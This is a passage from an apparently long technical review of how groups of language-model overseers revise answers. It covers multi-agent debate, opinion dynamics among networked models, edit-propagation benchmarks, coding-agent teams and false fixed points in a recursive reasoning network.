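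Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. In their model, each debater keeps a tally for every possible answer, picks an answer at random with probability proportional to its tally, and then adds everyone's picks to the tallies. If five debaters all start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five pick the right answer, so the tallies become 6 and 4, and the chance stays at 60%. This makes the chance a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Debate can move the group towards either answer, but it doesn't favour the right one.

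Each round changes the tallies by a smaller proportion, so the debaters' beliefs eventually settle. Where they settle depends on chance in the early rounds. If all five happen to be right at first, the probability jumps to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it drops to 30%. The beliefs can settle at many different levels, as they can when overseers average their estimates without an anchor.

Debate can also make a vote less useful even if it doesn't change the average debater's accuracy. If all the debaters end up copying one debater, they share the same errors, and a vote no longer corrects them, just as it didn't for identical copies of Hugh.

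Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy did stay roughly flat. But the Qwen model's arithmetic results are hard to reconcile with this. The vote was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds of debate the group was right only 67% of the time, compared with 81% for one model alone. Even if all five debaters had been right whenever the group was right, and two of the five whenever it was wrong, the average debater would have been right only 80% of the time. So debate probably made the debaters worse at arithmetic, which the theorem doesn't predict.

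The theorem requires each debater's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the debaters it reads. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate can beat a vote. The difference between the two theorems matters when right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if debaters give more weight to confident responses and confidence is correlated with correctness. By the same reasoning, debate would do harm if the most confident debaters were usually wrong.

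Choi and colleagues also tried to favour right answers. When they locked each right answer in place as soon as a debater gave it, the Qwen model's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. (The 70.8% for ordinary debate differs slightly from the figure in the table because the paper reports two values for one set of questions.) Locking answers this way requires knowing the right ones in advance, so two practical rules used the majority answer instead. They reached 75.2% and 75.8%, which is better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote.

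These debaters all answered the same single question, so the experiment is better evidence about shared errors than about trees. When several overseers work on the same node, an organiser might apply the result by collecting their answers separately before letting them read one another's.

### How strongly do language models influence one another?

Several studies from 2026 fit the averaging models from earlier sections to discussions between language models. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents, mainly Gemini models, exchanged opinions on random networks. Their disagreement shrank exponentially, and it took longer to halve on networks whose averaging matrix had a larger second eigenvalue, as the theory predicts. In simple averaging, disagreement halves every round if this eigenvalue is 0.5 and every 6.6 rounds if it is 0.9.

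The theory was less successful at predicting which opinion the agents would agree on, because they were drawn towards views they had acquired in training. To measure this effect, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They turned each post into a number between −1 and 1 and fitted several models of opinion change. Adding a pull towards a fixed opinion specific to each language model and topic reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%.

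Such a pull acts as an anchor but has no independent evidence behind it. If agents give 90% of the weight to one another's opinions and 10% to a built-in opinion of −0.2, and all start at 0.8, they reach −0.08 after 20 rounds and eventually settle at −0.2. Like other anchors, the pull leads revision to a single state, but any error in the built-in opinion becomes an error in the final answer. All copies of the same model would share that error.

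An anchor of this kind can also move the agents' opinions outside their initial range. For example, repeatedly averaging opinions between 40% and 60% can't produce 70%. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) gives this as the reason simple averaging models can't reproduce discussions that leave the initial range.

How strongly agents influence each other seems to depend heavily on their instructions. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told agents to hold on to their initial beliefs, and the median agent gave others a weight of 0.25. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents discussed a topic for 20 rounds and could choose whether to take their initial beliefs into account, and they gave others an average weight above 0.8.

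Liu and colleagues also prove a version of the earlier bound for overseers who make mistakes. If the agents' responses differ from the averaging rule by at most δ, their beliefs stay within 1.33δ of its predictions when no agent gives others a weight above 0.25, and within 5δ when the limit is 0.8. The bound depends on the most easily influenced agent, but the measured figures are medians and averages.

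Even when the agents settle on an answer, it may rest on very little information. Liu and colleagues prove that if every agent attends mainly to the same prominent source, the group's estimate can be no more accurate than the average of eight independent opinions, however large the group is. Spreading attention evenly only partly solves this, because agents with many neighbours still have more influence. If 11 agents, a root and its ten children, all estimate the same quantity and average their neighbours' figures, Liu and colleagues' formula gives the equivalent of only 3.6 independent opinions.

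No study appears to have measured the influence between overseers in an answer tree. In these experiments, agents discuss a shared question, so influence means persuasion, but in a tree, one answer may be an input to another. For example, the root of the cost tree responds to a change in labour with a weight of exactly 1 because it adds the figures correctly. The measured weights therefore can't be used directly in an influence matrix for a tree.

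### Carrying one change through everything that depends on it

Revision can also fail because an overseer doesn't notice that an answer needs to change. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested this with records such as travel plans, invoices and project schedules, which a model had built in conversation with a user. The user then asked for one local change. The model saw the whole record and the conversation, and had to update exactly the entries that depended on the change. An attempt succeeded only if the entire record was correct.

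In a single pass, success ranged from 68.3% for the weakest of six models to 93.0% for gpt-5.4-mini. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026. For most methods, more than half of the errors were missed updates. Removing the conversation, which often explained why one entry depended on another, lowered qwen3.5-122b's success rate from 90.3% to 81.7%.

Repeatedly reviewing one revision helped models less than making several separate revisions and choosing one. When a model reviewed its own revision four times, success rose by 0.5 to 8.2 percentage points. With the same number of calls, producing four separate revisions and choosing one raised success by 3.3 to 12.5 points. This suggests a model tends to overlook the same entries when it returns to its own work, while separate attempts miss different ones. Requiring five attempts to agree on each change lowered success by at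 least 13 points, because this rule discarded correct updates that only some attempts had found.

Dependencies are harder to find in prose. In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) changed one fact in artificial scientific papers and asked models to revise the rest. If a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, for example, the phrase "a few hundred items" also has to change. The models nearly always updated sentences that repeated the number. When the dependence was only implied, five systems corrected between 15% and 70% of the sentences. The best system's rate fell to 56% when it wrote a plan first.

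Both benchmarks are relevant to stale markers but not to gain, because they involve one model making a single change, with no feedback between overseers. An overseer who saw a marker would know that the dataset had shrunk, but would still have to find every affected phrase. If the overseer misses one and sends no further change, the markers disappear and the tree looks consistent.

### Teams working on the same files

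Teams of coding agents come closer to an answer tree, because different agents handle different parts of one project. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming tasks, some of which depended on others. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In some teams each task had an assigned agent, and in others the agents chose their own tasks while exchanging messages.

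Teams that chose their own tasks had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Agents that chose their own tasks sometimes edited the same file at once and overwrote each other's work, replaced files that teammates had finished, or started a task before the ones it depended on. Their teams' median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned tasks. However, agents that chose their own tasks spent less time waiting for a slow teammate.

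This supports two features of answer trees: a single overseer for each node and an order that respects dependencies. But the dependencies between tasks ran in only one direction, so the experiment tested the schedule but not whether feedback would converge.

Merged edits can still be inconsistent with each other. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace that guarantees identical copies for all agents that have received the same edits, whatever order the edits arrived in. The copies agree on a state x, but x may not satisfy F(x) = x. For example, if one agent deletes a function while another adds a line that uses it, everyone can end up with the same broken file. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies such failures, in which agents work from outdated information and their changes merge cleanly but fail tests when combined.

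According to *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), an agent can make a correct edit without a frozen copy of the whole project, as long as the files it has read don't change while it works. The stale markers in an answer tree use the same idea. The system in *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notifies an agent when a file it has read changes, and the agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that depended on it. This could save a lot of repeated work, but it requires the ability that Kikuta and Kruthof found unreliable.

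### False fixed points in a recursive network

The clearest example of revision settling on wrong answers comes from a small neural network rather than a group of overseers. A hierarchical reasoning model solves puzzles by repeatedly applying the same update to a hidden state, a long list of numbers that can be decoded into an answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examined one that solved 54.5% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

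The network's training method assumes that a correct solution is a fixed point. On the hard puzzles, the network kept any correct solution it found. But on puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it found and kept the solution only about 75% of the time. In the other cases, it changed right answers to wrong ones or never found the right answer. Ren and Liu attribute this to training on hard puzzles alone. When they added easier versions to the training data, the problem disappeared, and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose to 59.9%.

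On hard puzzles, the network could get stuck at a false fixed point. In one example with a true and a false fixed point, the network moved towards whichever was closer to its starting state. It sometimes stayed near the false one for many steps before jumping to the correct solution, and sometimes it never left. Small changes between steps were therefore weak evidence that it had found the correct answer.

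Ren and Liu suggest that false fixed points are arrangements with few repeated digits, where small changes add conflicts before they remove any. The simulations of reflective equilibrium could stop for a similar reason, at combinations that no single step improved. However, Ren and Liu caution that they haven't shown the network minimises the number of conflicts.

The network was more accurate when it started from different places. Swapping digits throughout a puzzle, such as changing every 3 to a 7 and every 7 to a 3, leaves its logic unchanged but gives the network a new input. Using nine such variants and taking a vote among the runs that finished raised accuracy from 54.5% to 73.2%. Combining this with easier training puzzles and ten saved versions of the network raised it to 96.9%.

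The comparison with answer trees is only an analogy, since the parts of a hidden state aren't answers that separate overseers can check. Still, the experiment gives some support to restarting from different answers when a tree may have several fixed points, as long as different runs fail on different questions, as they did in the experiment.
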